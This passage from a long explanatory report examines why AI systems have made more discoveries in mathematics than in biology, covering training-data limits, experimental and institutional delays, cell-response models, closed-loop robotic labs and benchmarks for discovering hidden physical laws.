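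Part of the fall in scores may come from how the system selected its ideas. If it picks the most impressive of thousands, some will be chosen because of luck or good presentation, and their scores will drop when people see results. A lack of laboratory know-how cannot be the whole explanation, because the work was in research on language models, where experiments run on computers. The ideas came from a system described in 2024, which current models have long surpassed, but the warning about early ratings is likely to stay relevant longer than the scores. Co-Scientist's plan for MYC impressed the biologists who read it, but many of the ideas that Si and colleagues' experts later carried out had also impressed reviewers at first.

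### Which limits more training could remove

Bisht and colleagues call these shortcomings inherent to current methods of training and deployment. They do not claim that AI scientists are impossible, and several of their proposed remedies are new kinds of training. It is therefore useful to distinguish limits that developers could remove with existing methods from limits that would require new ones.

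One experiment shows directly that the choice of training data affects what a model can discover. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) studies *monofacts*, which are facts that occur exactly once in the training data. Its theory starts from the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical result. If 20% of the observations in a large sample are of things that appear only once, the next observation has about a 20% chance of being something new. A large share of monofacts is therefore a sign that much remains unseen.

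Some unseen statements are plausible in the light of the data. Suppose that each of these has a chance between α and β of being true, and that a fraction ρ (rho) of the model's unseen output consists of wild guesses instead. If μ (mu) is the share of monofacts in the training data, the probability that the model produces a new truth lies roughly between

α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ.

This leaves out corrections for small samples and for a model whose probabilities are badly calibrated. More monofacts raise both limits, but the model produces falsehoods along with the discoveries. It produces one plausible falsehood for every discovery if half of the plausible statements are true, and 99 if only one in 100 is true.

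To test the theory, the researchers trained two small open models on equal-sized sets of examples with different shares of monofacts. A material counted as a monofact if no other example in the set combined the same elements. The models then had to name materials that had entered a public database after the training examples were collected. With 16 guesses each time, one model named 21.3% of them after training without monofacts and 27.8% after training only on monofacts. The effect remained when the researchers held the variety of the training set constant, but it disappeared when they trained on the same examples three or five times. Experiments on DNA sequences showed the same trend.

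The gain is real but modest, and the model achieved much of its performance without any monofacts. The task was also narrow, because the prompt gave the material's elements, properties and crystal geometry, and the model had only to work out the formula. No one knows whether the effect holds in frontier models. If it does, records of failed experiments could be doubly useful, since many would describe something that appears nowhere else.

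The narrow range of ideas looks like the easiest of the four limits to remove. Developers control the preference stage of training, and researchers have already proposed versions that preserve the spread of raters' opinions instead of pushing every answer towards the average. But if the narrowness comes from the text that all companies train on, changing the preference stage will do little to fix it.

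Training could probably also make models better at giving up a hypothesis. The simulated chemistry exercise has a known answer, so a developer can reward an agent for reaching it. Ríos-García and colleagues suggest using such tasks to reward good reasoning along the way. It is unclear whether a habit learned in a simulation would carry over to a real laboratory, where results are messier.

More training on published papers cannot supply what the papers leave out, so somebody has to record it first. Failed experiments are easier to record, because laboratories could deposit the results in a shared collection, and the chemistry studies suggest that a few thousand varied examples can be more useful than 100,000 similar ones. Tacit knowledge is harder to record because experts often cannot put it into words. Bisht and colleagues suggest annotated videos of laboratory work, which would be expensive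 to make.

Choosing a better question is the hardest of the four to train, because models can't check a question's worth against a known answer, and it may take years to find out whether it was worth asking. Models could learn from public reviews of papers and research proposals, which contain examples of experts making such judgements. But reviewers can be wrong about which proposals matter, and models would learn their mistakes too. This limit comes close to the training version of the argument about verifiers, because developers cannot easily reward a model for asking good questions when it is hard for anyone to judge which questions are good.

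### Recombination and new concepts

The mathematical results of 2026, including the first counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, refute the simplest criticism of language models, that they cannot produce anything new. Some mathematicians, including Fields medallists, accept the results but say that the proofs recombine known methods and open few new lines of inquiry. Thomas Wolf similarly complains that models fill in the space between known facts.

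The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture shows how much recombination can achieve. The problem is to place n points in a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A square grid does surprisingly well if the spacing is right. In a large grid, most points have only four others at a distance of one step. But 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each point away from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65 steps. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes those distances exactly one unit. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give each point even more neighbours at unit distance.

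Even so, the number of pairs in a grid grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI's model disproved this by finding arrangements that exceed such a bound for some fixed ε, however large n becomes. It used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers.

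The link seems less strange in hindsight, because the points of a square grid form one of these systems, the Gaussian integers. The proof also relies on a deep theorem that mathematicians already knew, so in that sense it recombines existing ideas. But the conjecture had stood for about 80 years, even though anyone could have tried to combine the two subjects. Dwarkesh Patel had asked why models never made this kind of connection.

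Bisht and colleagues accept that models can connect distant fields, and compare this to Claude Shannon's use of probability theory and electrical engineering to found information theory. Shannon both recombined existing ideas and opened a new line of inquiry, so the example weakens the distinction between the two. They consider a model unlikely, however, to produce an idea that contradicts its training text. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile for years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern.

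The two refuted conjectures are only a partial answer to this. A model trained towards consensus did go against what Erdős had expected. But mathematicians know that a conjecture may be false, and many papers discuss how one might fail. Crystallographers, by contrast, treated their rule as settled. No AI result in mathematics has yet overturned a result the field regarded as proved, and none should if the existing proofs are correct. Mathematics is therefore a poor place to look for an equivalent of Shechtman's discovery.

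It is also too early to tell how much further research the new proofs will lead to, because a line of inquiry takes years to develop. Most human papers do not start one either. The criticism would be stronger if, several years from now, mathematicians were citing the AI results but using none of their ideas.

Inventing a concept may be a different skill from combining existing ones. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested a very simple case: whether a model that had learned arithmetic without zero could work out how zero behaves. The researchers trained models on 10,000 sums using the digits 1 to 9, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. The symbol 0 could appear at the end of an answer like 10, but never as a number by itself. They then tested the models on sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. Some models had first learned English from web text stripped of mathematical symbols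 and nearly all numerals.

At first, none of the models could handle zero, whether or not they had learned English. They could handle other digits when the researchers withheld one of those instead. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and those that had learned English needed about half as many. Language seems to help a model learn a new concept, but in this experiment people had to supply the concept.

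The larger models had 124 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2, which was released in 2019. Frontier models are much larger and can reason at length before answering, whereas the models in the experiment answered immediately. Researchers can't simply repeat the experiment with a frontier model, because it has already read about zero many times. Humans also took many centuries to get from the first Babylonian symbol for an empty place to Brahmagupta's rules for zero as a number in 628. A small network's failure to make that step at once is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

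Zeng and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that no learner can reach a more powerful set of concepts from a weaker one, because to test a new concept as a hypothesis, the learner must already be able to express it. This argument would apply to people as much as to models. Yet people did come to use zero as a number, so either the argument is wrong or they could express the concept all along. Either way, the argument gives no reason to think that models are more limited than people.

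Much of medicine may not need new concepts. Robin's proposal to treat dry macular degeneration with a glaucoma drug recombined facts already in the literature, and many useful treatments could be found the same way. If recombination was enough to refute Erdős's conjecture, an inability to invent concepts cannot explain why models have found so few new uses for old drugs. A more likely reason is the lack of records showing which of the many plausible combinations laboratories have already tried without success.

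## The view that experiments, data and institutions set the pace

Even with a full record of what laboratories had already tried, somebody would still have to fund, get permission for and run the next experiment. The biologist Ran Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that these steps set the pace of biomedical research and that AI currently improves almost none of them. Writing a few weeks after *Nature* published the papers on Robin and Co-Scientist, he accepts that such systems can do weeks or months of reading and analysis in hours, but he does not think reading and analysis delay most projects.

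Blekhman lists the steps that set the pace of research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and most proposals need years of revision first. Getting approval from separate committees for work on people and on animals, and having universities' lawyers negotiate agreements to share data and materials, takes many months. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many more months, and for some diseases researchers can't make the first useful measurement until the animals are old. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and peer review adds more delay. Blekhman gives no sources for these durations, which must vary a great deal between projects.

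Mathematicians also apply for grants and wait for referees, and AI companies can sometimes skip these steps. OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts without waiting for peer review, and a company with its own money and laboratory, such as Anthropic, does not need a grant to do biology. Only delays that mathematics does not have could explain a gap between the two subjects. These are chiefly the time it takes to grow cells, breed animals, get ethics approval and recruit patients.

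### Amdahl's law

Blekhman's argument relies on Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster. If that part takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the new total time, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − p) + p / s.

Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project, and that AI does them 100 times as fast. The project would then take 4.95% less time, so a five-year project would finish about three months early. If AI sped up 40% of the work by the same factor, the project would run about 1.66 times as fast and take about three years. Even faster AI would hardly help, because the other 60% of the work limits the speedup to 1.67 times.

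Dario Amodei has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold gain. To achieve that, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work if the rest took as long as it does now.

The answer therefore depends mostly on p, and Blekhman's 5% is assumed rather than measured. In mathematics p is close to 100%, since nearly all the work is thinking, calculating and checking, so the law gives a simple reason for mathematics to advance first. In biology p varies between studies, from a search through existing DNA sequences, which is almost entirely analysis, to a study of ageing mice, which is mostly waiting.

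Amdahl's law also treats the rest of the project as fixed, but better ideas could make some of the experiments unnecessary. Suppose reading takes 5% of a project and ten equal rounds of experiments take the other 95%, with only the last round succeeding. If a model's advice leads to the same result in five rounds, the project takes 47.5% less time, even though each experiment takes as long as before. Slow experiments are therefore a reason to want good hypotheses, and Amdahl's law can't be used on its own to work out how much a better model would help.

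Institutions can shorten some of the delays without AI. Capable, a company in San Francisco, says its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. Blekhman points out that Capable got its speed by building its own animal facility, having protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. He wants universities and funders to make similar changes, and thinks deciding on grants within four weeks would help more than faster data analysis.

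Blekhman expects AI's gains in science to be delayed rather than permanently limited, as they were with computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains came in the late 1990s, after companies had reorganised their work around computers. Some paperwork is already faster. R&D World reports that the drug company Novo Nordisk now drafts clinical study reports in minutes, which used to take a team of writers weeks. That shortens one institutional step, but it does not speed up patient enrolment or the progress of a disease.

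### What AlphaFold had

A laboratory with no administrative delays might still lack the data to train a good model. AlphaFold is the usual example of what good data makes possible. For decades, laboratories had added the protein structures they determined to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which now holds about 246,000 of them. Every entry gives the positions of a protein's atoms in a standard format. Developers also had CASP, a public contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. Because teams could not see the answers, a good score showed that a method worked on new proteins.

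AlphaFold also used comparisons between related proteins in different species, which give clues about the changes a protein's structure can tolerate. Melissa Du, in *The Scientist and the Simulator*, notes that other celebrated scientific models had a similar advantage. Google DeepMind trained its weather model on decades of output from physics-based forecasting, and it checked the candidates from its crystal-finding model with a standard calculation from quantum physics.

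Most of biology has no such archive, contest or theory. Du contrasts a cell with a gas, whose behaviour physicists can predict from its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. A typical human cell contains about 10 billion protein molecules, and its behaviour depends on which ones they are, so biologists have to measure much of what a physicist could calculate for a gas. They have confirmed relatively little so far. One large database lists hundreds of millions of protein sequences, most with only computer-generated descriptions. Even among the 575,503 entries that curators have reviewed, only about a fifth have direct evidence that the protein exists.

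Blind contests are becoming more common. In one in November 2026, more than 270 participants predicted how strongly 750 compounds block enzymes that break down drugs, and the measurements were withheld until the end. Ben Birnbaum, a co-founder of the winning company, Inductive (2026), said that data is the bottleneck to AI progressing in chemistry as it has in coding and mathematics. He has an interest in saying this, because his company's business depends on assembling such data.

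### Predicting how cells respond

The data argument is easiest to examine in gene perturbation research, where biologists turn one or two genes up or down and measure how the activity of the cell's other genes changes. A model that reliably predicted the results could replace many laboratory tests. Developers have therefore built *foundation models* of cells, which learn general patterns from measurements of millions of cells and are then adapted to particular tasks.

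In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. They used data from an experiment that had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models on all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other half.

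One crude method added the two single-gene effects. Suppose a third gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is normally 5.0, rises to 5.8 when biologists turn up gene A, and falls to 4.7 when they turn up gene B. The method predicts 5.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 5.5 when they turn up both. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this method. Adding effects cannot detect *interactions*, in which a pair's effect differs from the sum of the single-gene effects. But the models found interactions no better than a method that always predicted no change from an untreated cell.

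The researchers then tested predictions for genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average response to all the perturbations in the training set. The best predictions came from a linear model that had learned from perturbations in a different cell line. Learning from large collections of undisturbed cells helped very little. This supports a specific version of the data argument, that the models lacked records of what happens when somebody intervenes in a cell.

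The comparison used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and the choice of score affects the result. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, says that simple methods do better on many benchmarks, but that foundation models do better on some measures used in newer ones. It concludes that "the jury is still out". *VCBench* (2026) adds that a simple linear method can match the overall pattern of a cell's response and still make large errors about which genes respond.

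The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, tried to give the field its own version of CASP. In its first contest, teams predicted the effects of turning down genes in human embryonic stem cells. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models did not yet consistently beat naive methods. Almost all of them did worse than the naive prediction on average error across all genes, and another measure turned out to reward teams for exaggerating the size of their predicted changes. The winning entry combined deep learning with ordinary statistics.

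### What later models achieved

The second contest was harder because teams had to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes in cell lines for which they had data only on undisturbed cells. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that this task is closer to what biologists need, because many important cells, such as those from rare tissues, are hard or impossible to perturb in a laboratory.

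The leading teams relied on real experiments in other cells and adjusted the results to the new cells, according to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, using data from more than 200 cell lines. Two independent researchers came second with 0.33, using only public data. They had collected 222 datasets from 128 studies and worked hard to make them comparable, since laboratories differed in their methods and in how they named genes. A large private dataset probably helped Illumina, but the two researchers beat hundreds of other teams by using public data carefully.

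Even the best models missed much of what makes one cell type different from another. When biologists turned down the same gene in different cell lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, while the leading models predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The models also predicted too many effects. A perturbation typically significantly changed the activity of 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500 in the validation round. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models did not yet add much to looking up a real measurement from another cell line.

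A stronger result came in December. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model trained on more than 564 million cell profiles. The model predicts how a cell's response will differ from the average response, so it does not have to learn the changes that most treatments cause. The researchers compared it with eight other methods in 32 settings and scored each method against the best result that experimental noise allows. CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

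CellGemma beat the average in all 32 settings, so the 2025 finding no longer holds for every deep-learning model. But the gain varied a lot. On the stem cells from Arc's first contest, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.16, compared with 0.11 for the average. These figures come from CellGemma's developers, and the comparison did not include Illumina's method.

The team then tested some predictions in a laboratory. They wanted thyroid cancer cells to display more of a protein called GPNMB, so that engineered immune cells could recognise and kill them. CellGemma screened nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 compounds on a computer. Several of the drugs it selected raised GPNMB, and in the experiment shown in Google DeepMind's *CellGemma*, the immune cells eliminated cancer cells that they could not clear without the drug. The effects differed between cell lines, and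 no patient has received the treatment.

It is uncertain whether more data would be enough. The research organisation Biohub (2026) has committed $500 million to building models of the cell, which it says need "orders of magnitude more data". But the quality of the measurements also matters. The company Cellular Intelligence reports that noise limited models of cells much more than models of protein sequences in a study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels. Many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell, and measuring more cells in the same way may not make up for that.

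Genomics suggests that plentiful data may not be enough. DNA sequences are abundant and getting cheaper, but *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?* (Orvieto, 2026) cites an evaluation in which large DNA models had no substantial advantage over methods from the last decade. Orvieto thinks the field needs models designed for DNA, as well as difficult shared benchmarks that AI researchers and biologists would have to write together.

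### Models that reason and models that simulate

Du separates two kinds of model that people often confuse when discussing AI in science. A reasoning model, which she calls a "scientist", reads the literature, connects studies, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments. A "simulator" learns from measurements to predict a physical outcome, such as a protein's shape or a cell's response to a drug. Claude and Gemini are reasoning models, and AlphaFold is a simulator.

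The distinction helps explain why skill in mathematics need not carry over to biology. Reasoning alone will not reveal how a particular liver cell responds to a new compound if the published papers lack the necessary measurements. Du concludes that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI should not expect to cure diseases with reasoning models alone, and that simulators and the laboratories that supply their data need separate investment. She works for a company that develops models for science, so she is also arguing for investment in her own field.

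In practice, reasoning models and simulators work together. In Anthropic's binder campaign, for example, Claude ran protein-design programs as tools. The two kinds of model also overlap, since CellGemma is a simulator built on a small general-purpose language model. Genentech (2026) tested models on predicting which genes matter most in 1,920 published gene-editing screens. General language models with no extra training did better than both language models specialised for biology and simpler methods trained on the task, though all scored far below the estimated maximum. Because the screens are public, the general models' training data may have described some of the results. Either way, text evidently contains some information about how cells behave.

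### A slow experiment is an expensive verifier

This view overlaps considerably with the view that biology lacks cheap ways to verify results. Stef van Grieken, who runs the protein-engineering company Cradle, told R&D World that an experiment costs his company from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars and that feedback takes weeks to months, whereas a coding model can run a test within minutes. That comparison could support either view. Capable's advance approvals are another example of the overlap, since part of the burden of checking a drug in mice is administrative.

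Data can also be used to build a verifier, such as a simulator of cell responses. If the simulator were accurate enough, a reasoning model could test thousands of ideas on it before any lab experiments. A simulator that predicts 500 changes where about 30 occur is not yet accurate enough, because its false positives would still need expensive lab tests.

The two views differ about what a cheap assay would change. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop and tests on cells take two of those years. An instant, free assay would cut the total to eight years, making development only 1.25 times as fast. Researchers would still need approval for animal and human studies, and would still have to recruit patients and wait to see whether they improved. The assay also would not supply missing data about other tissues. Wang and colleagues note that over 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical development,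 often because acting on the chosen target does not change the disease across different patients. A cheaper test of whether a drug hits its target would not prevent those failures.

Someone who blames the lack of verifiers can point out that a clinical trial is also a verifier by the definition used here. But this makes the two explanations harder to tell apart and leaves out a practical difference. If the problem is a lack of cheap checks, money should go into better assays, whereas if Blekhman is right, much of it should go into faster approvals, shared facilities and people to run them.

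Laboratory constraints can also change which idea gets tested. A reader's comment on Blekhman's essay describes an example from Robin's work on macular degeneration. Robin proposed taking retinal cells directly from tissue and feeding them fragments of light-sensing cells, the waste they clear in the eye. The laboratory instead used a standard cell line and beads, which were available and quicker to use but made the test less like the disease.

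### Slow drugs and missing hypotheses

The argument that institutional and physical delays hold back discovery is strongest for treatments. The proposal to use ripasudil was announced in May 2025, and nobody could have proved by the end of 2026 that the drug preserves sight, however intelligent the system that proposed it. Delay may also make AI look less productive than human biologists. Human researchers report discoveries every week because thousands of projects they began years ago keep finishing. Projects that began with a frontier model's idea in 2026 have had too little time to produce results at a similar rate.

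The explanation works less well for hypotheses. Proposing one requires no mice, patients or ethics committee, and Co-Scientist produced its strategies against MYC overnight. If experiments were the only serious constraint, specialists should already have a large backlog of ideas from models that they find striking and want to test. There are some examples, including the MYC proposal, but no public evidence of a large backlog. Blekhman's supporters could reply that nobody knows which ideas are good until the experiments are done. But funders often award grants to untested ideas, so specialists must believe they can recognise some of the promising ones. The earlier comparison of research ideas before and after people carried them out showed that specialists' judgement is fallible.

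Findings from public data are even harder to reconcile with this view. Anthropic's agents noticed the ART system in existing sequences without waiting for an approval or an experiment. Models can search much of biology's public data in the same way, so laboratory delays cannot explain why they have not made many more such finds. Institutional limits may be part of the reason, since access to protected human genomes can take months to arrange and companies restricted their best models for biological work. Public data may also contain fewer answers than their volume suggests, because people collected them to answer other questions.

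## What models achieve when a verifier is supplied

If checking is the main obstacle, models should make discoveries when researchers give them a good way to check answers. They have tried this outside pure mathematics by having models speed up programs, direct robots that test biochemical recipes, work out the laws of invented worlds, and do research on AI itself.

### Faster programs and the apple-picking model

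METR's optimisation records showed no clear acceleration, even though making programs faster should be one of the easiest cases for AI. METR researchers Cunningham and Shetty (2026) had already suggested a possible reason in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. The paper compares undiscovered improvements to apples on a tree, and an AI agent to a robot that picks them faster and more cheaply than a person. The robot can't reach the upper branches, so it soon clears the low ones and then makes almost no progress, however long it runs.

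In symbols, suppose that a share λ (lambda) of the apples is within the agent's reach. Let H and A be the amounts spent on people and on agents, and let h and a be the rates at which people and agents find apples. The share still on the tree is

λ · e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ) · e^(−hH).

The term multiplied by λ covers the low apples, which both people and AI can pick, and the rest covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

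As a made-up example, suppose that agents can find 40% of the improvements, and that each $1,000 spent yields 1 improvement from agents or 0.1 from people.

| Amount spent | Share found by agents alone | Share found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $3,000 | 38% | 26% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

Agents are well ahead at first, but people draw level at about $5,000, and spending another $5,000 on agents finds almost nothing. One agent can therefore be worth as much as one person, even though two agents are worth much less than two people. The best plan is to begin with agents and switch to people once an extra dollar buys as much from either. That happens when spending on agents reaches

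(1/a) · ln( λ(a − h) / ((1 − λ)h) ).

With these figures, the switch to people comes after about $1,790. Spending the rest of a $10,000 budget on people would bring the share found to 71%, more than either could find alone.

Forecasts of AI-driven research often assume that AI will multiply what researchers can do or replace them, and both assumptions imply a lasting acceleration. The apple-picking model instead implies a jump whenever a stronger AI model raises λ. After each jump, people keep finding the remaining improvements at the same proportional rate as before.

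Many of the improvements agents have made do look like easy ones. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, including adjusted settings, and together they cut the training time by about 11%. In the nanoGPT speedrun, two AI contributions each cut the time by about 1%, one by calling faster library code and the other by combining two operations on the chip. Muon, a training method that people developed in the same contest, cut the time by 21%, and developers have since used it for far larger models. Epoch AI's test on Erdős problems also fits this pattern, because success depended more on the problem than on chance.

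The model defines a low apple as whatever an agent can easily pick, so it can't explain why some improvements are out of reach. Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of that reach are also imprecise. In one place they estimate that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of about a week of professional work to a well-studied problem, and in another about a month. The model also predicts jumps, but most of METR's series show none. Explaining this requires the added assumption that people had already picked the low apples, which is plausible for contests that have run for years.

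The records may also be flat because companies keep their best results private or use AI mainly on their own systems. METR quotes Google DeepMind on a 23% speedup to an important part of Gemini's training, and OpenAI on a gain of more than 15% in how efficiently it generates text, neither of which would count in a public contest. Anthropic also limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help develop frontier models, which may have kept outsiders from using its full ability on related problems. Low spending could explain why nobody has used AI to beat the record for compressing Wikipedia. It explains the nanoGPT series less well, because the researcher Jerry Tworek remarked that people have already put a lot of AI effort into that contest with little result.

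If the apple-picking model is right, cheap scoring helps only where people have missed improvements within an agent's reach. Popular speed contests may have few such improvements left, but biology may have many, because biologists have been able to test only a small fraction of the possibilities. A cheap assay could then bring a burst of results in biology, even though timing entries did not do so in speed contests.

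### Robots that test recipes

An experiment with GPT-5 gives some support to that idea. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected the model to a Ginkgo Bioworks robotic laboratory in Boston. This created a *closed-loop laboratory*, in which a model chooses experiments, robots run them and the results go back to the model.

The task was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with an extract of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. The many ingredients interact, so it is hard to guess which mixture will work best. The test protein glows green, and its brightness shows how much of it a mixture has made. Each round had four steps:

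1. GPT-5 designed plates of experiments, each with 78 different mixtures in four copies.
2. A program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out.
3. The robots combined the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours and measured the glow.
4. GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote an interpretation and designed the next plates.

Six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 of the project's about 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. The yield per litre also rose by 27%.

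A 20-hour check fails Wei's condition that checks should take seconds. The project succeeded anyway because the robots could run hundreds of tiny reactions at once. At the new recipe's prices, the ingredients for one reaction cost less than three cents. Running many checks in parallel can apparently make up for a delay of a day, although it could hardly make up for one of several years.

Part of the saving came from the standard protocol, not from GPT-5's choices. Olsen's recipe cost $1,676 per litre of mixture and the new one costs about $1,283, a difference of $393. Reagents such as salts and sugars made up only about $143 of the old cost, so at least $250 of the saving must have come from using less DNA and less bacterial extract. The standard protocol set the amounts of both. GPT-5 found mixtures that gave a high yield with those smaller amounts.

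People also reformulated some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them accurately, and they improved the DNA and the extract after the third round. In the fourth round they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and Olsen's paper. Performance jumped in that round, and it is impossible to say how much each change contributed. But GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients behind Olsen's record before it received the paper.

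In the first three rounds, the project also tried using a language model as a verifier. Acting as a senior scientist, the model scored the proposed plates before the robots ran them. Both high-scoring and low-scoring plates produced good recipes, and costs kept falling in rounds when the team chose plates at random. The evidence isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the model's scores added little to the robots' measurements.

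An earlier closed-loop laboratory in Japan had a mixed result. Fushimi, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *Development of the autonomous lab system to support biotechnology research*, tried to improve the growth and glutamic acid output of a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that overproduces the acid. The planner was Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method rather than a frontier model, which makes predictions from the results so far and uses them to choose the next mixtures. It adjusted the amounts of four salts in the liquid the bacteria grew in.

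For growth, this method needed only eight starting measurements and three rounds of eight mixtures each to find a mixture in which the bacteria grew 94.7% more than in the ordinary medium. The best increase in a systematic trial of 256 mixtures was 77.3%.

The same method and robots increased glutamic acid only slightly, although the laboratory could measure it automatically too. Fushimi and colleagues think that the cells control its concentration to protect themselves from changes in acidity and in osmotic pressure, which pushes water into or out of a cell. They suggest adding the pressure inside the cells, or the acidity, to the system's variables. If they are right, more tests of the four salts would not have helped.

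A frontier model might have done better than Bayesian optimisation at spotting missing ingredients. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 that were not on Ginkgo's original list, and several ended up in the best recipes. This extended the search only slightly, but Bayesian optimisation cannot do it at all because it only adjusts the variables it is given.

Tuning a recipe counts as a discovery under some definitions, including METR's, because a cheaper recipe advances public knowledge. Smith and colleagues place their work within what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", which solves problems inside an accepted framework. They also tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, and it made only six in amounts large enough to see in a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also cautions that the main result concerns one protein and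 one production system. The cheaper recipe is a useful technical improvement, but a much smaller result than explaining a disease.

The evidence for the recipe is also stronger than the evidence for GPT-5's explanations of it. For example, GPT-5 proposed that an ingredient called spermidine raises yields by stabilising nucleic acids and helping the machinery that builds proteins. In the last round, mixtures with spermidine had nearly twice the median yield of those without it. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures contained spermidine, so they may also have been better in other ways. Measuring the glow can identify a good recipe but doesn't show why it works. Smith and colleagues say these explanations need further experiments.

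### Worlds with unknown rules

Explanations are easier to check in a simulated world, because the designer knows the true law. In NewtonBench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, an agent experiments on a simulated system to recover a hidden equation. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. The hidden laws are altered versions of real ones, so an agent can't simply recall them.

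Suppose gravity in one such world weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square. An agent that doubles the distance between two masses will see the force fall to an eighth of its original strength, whereas real gravity would fall to a quarter. Further trials can rule out other formulas that give the same ratio.

Checking the answers is quick. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), a language model judged whether each submitted equation matched the true one, ignoring the values of constants. A separate score measured prediction errors on 5,000 inputs.

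These conditions are much easier than those in a laboratory. The same study ran the tasks without measurement noise, and *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that the relevant variables in NewtonBench are already known. Finding the relevant variable seems to have been the hard part of the glutamic acid project. A model could therefore do well on NewtonBench and still have trouble with biology projects like that one.

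Other benchmarks leave the agent more to work out. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) gives an agent a limited budget for experiments on particles that move under a hidden force. The agent decides what to vary and receives separate scores for predicting new movements and explaining the force law. In another mode, the agent does not choose the experiments, so comparing the two modes shows how much its choices matter.

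*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses simulated scenes with objects such as balls. Fourteen of its 15 basic scenes each change one physical law. The other follows ordinary physics and serves as a control, because any changed law an agent reports there is a false positive.

ARC-AGI-3, another interactive benchmark, shows how quickly frontier models are improving at unfamiliar tasks. An agent must explore strange visual environments and act to reach a goal, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the benchmark launched in March. The foundation's later reports, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, give about 30% for Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for Astra in September.

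On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% when run with different software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works from. The foundation treats Astra's 62.7% as the score to compare with other models, but the gap between the two shows that software can greatly affect performance. In Ríos-García and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the choice of software explained very little of the variation in success.

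This rapid rise is evidence against the view that models will always struggle with situations unlike those in their training text. It fits the view that models are held back by a lack of verifiers, because an environment responds immediately to each action and costs little to run. Developers may also have trained their models on similar environments, which would support the training version of that view. But somebody designed the rules of these environments, and people can work them out. A perfect score would show that a model can learn new rules as well as people can, but not that it can find a law of nature that nobody has found.

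### Research with and without a score

Two studies of machine-learning research come closest to comparing the same model with and without a good verifier, because both used Claude Opus 4.8. Machine-learning research runs on computers, so laboratory delays can't explain a failure.

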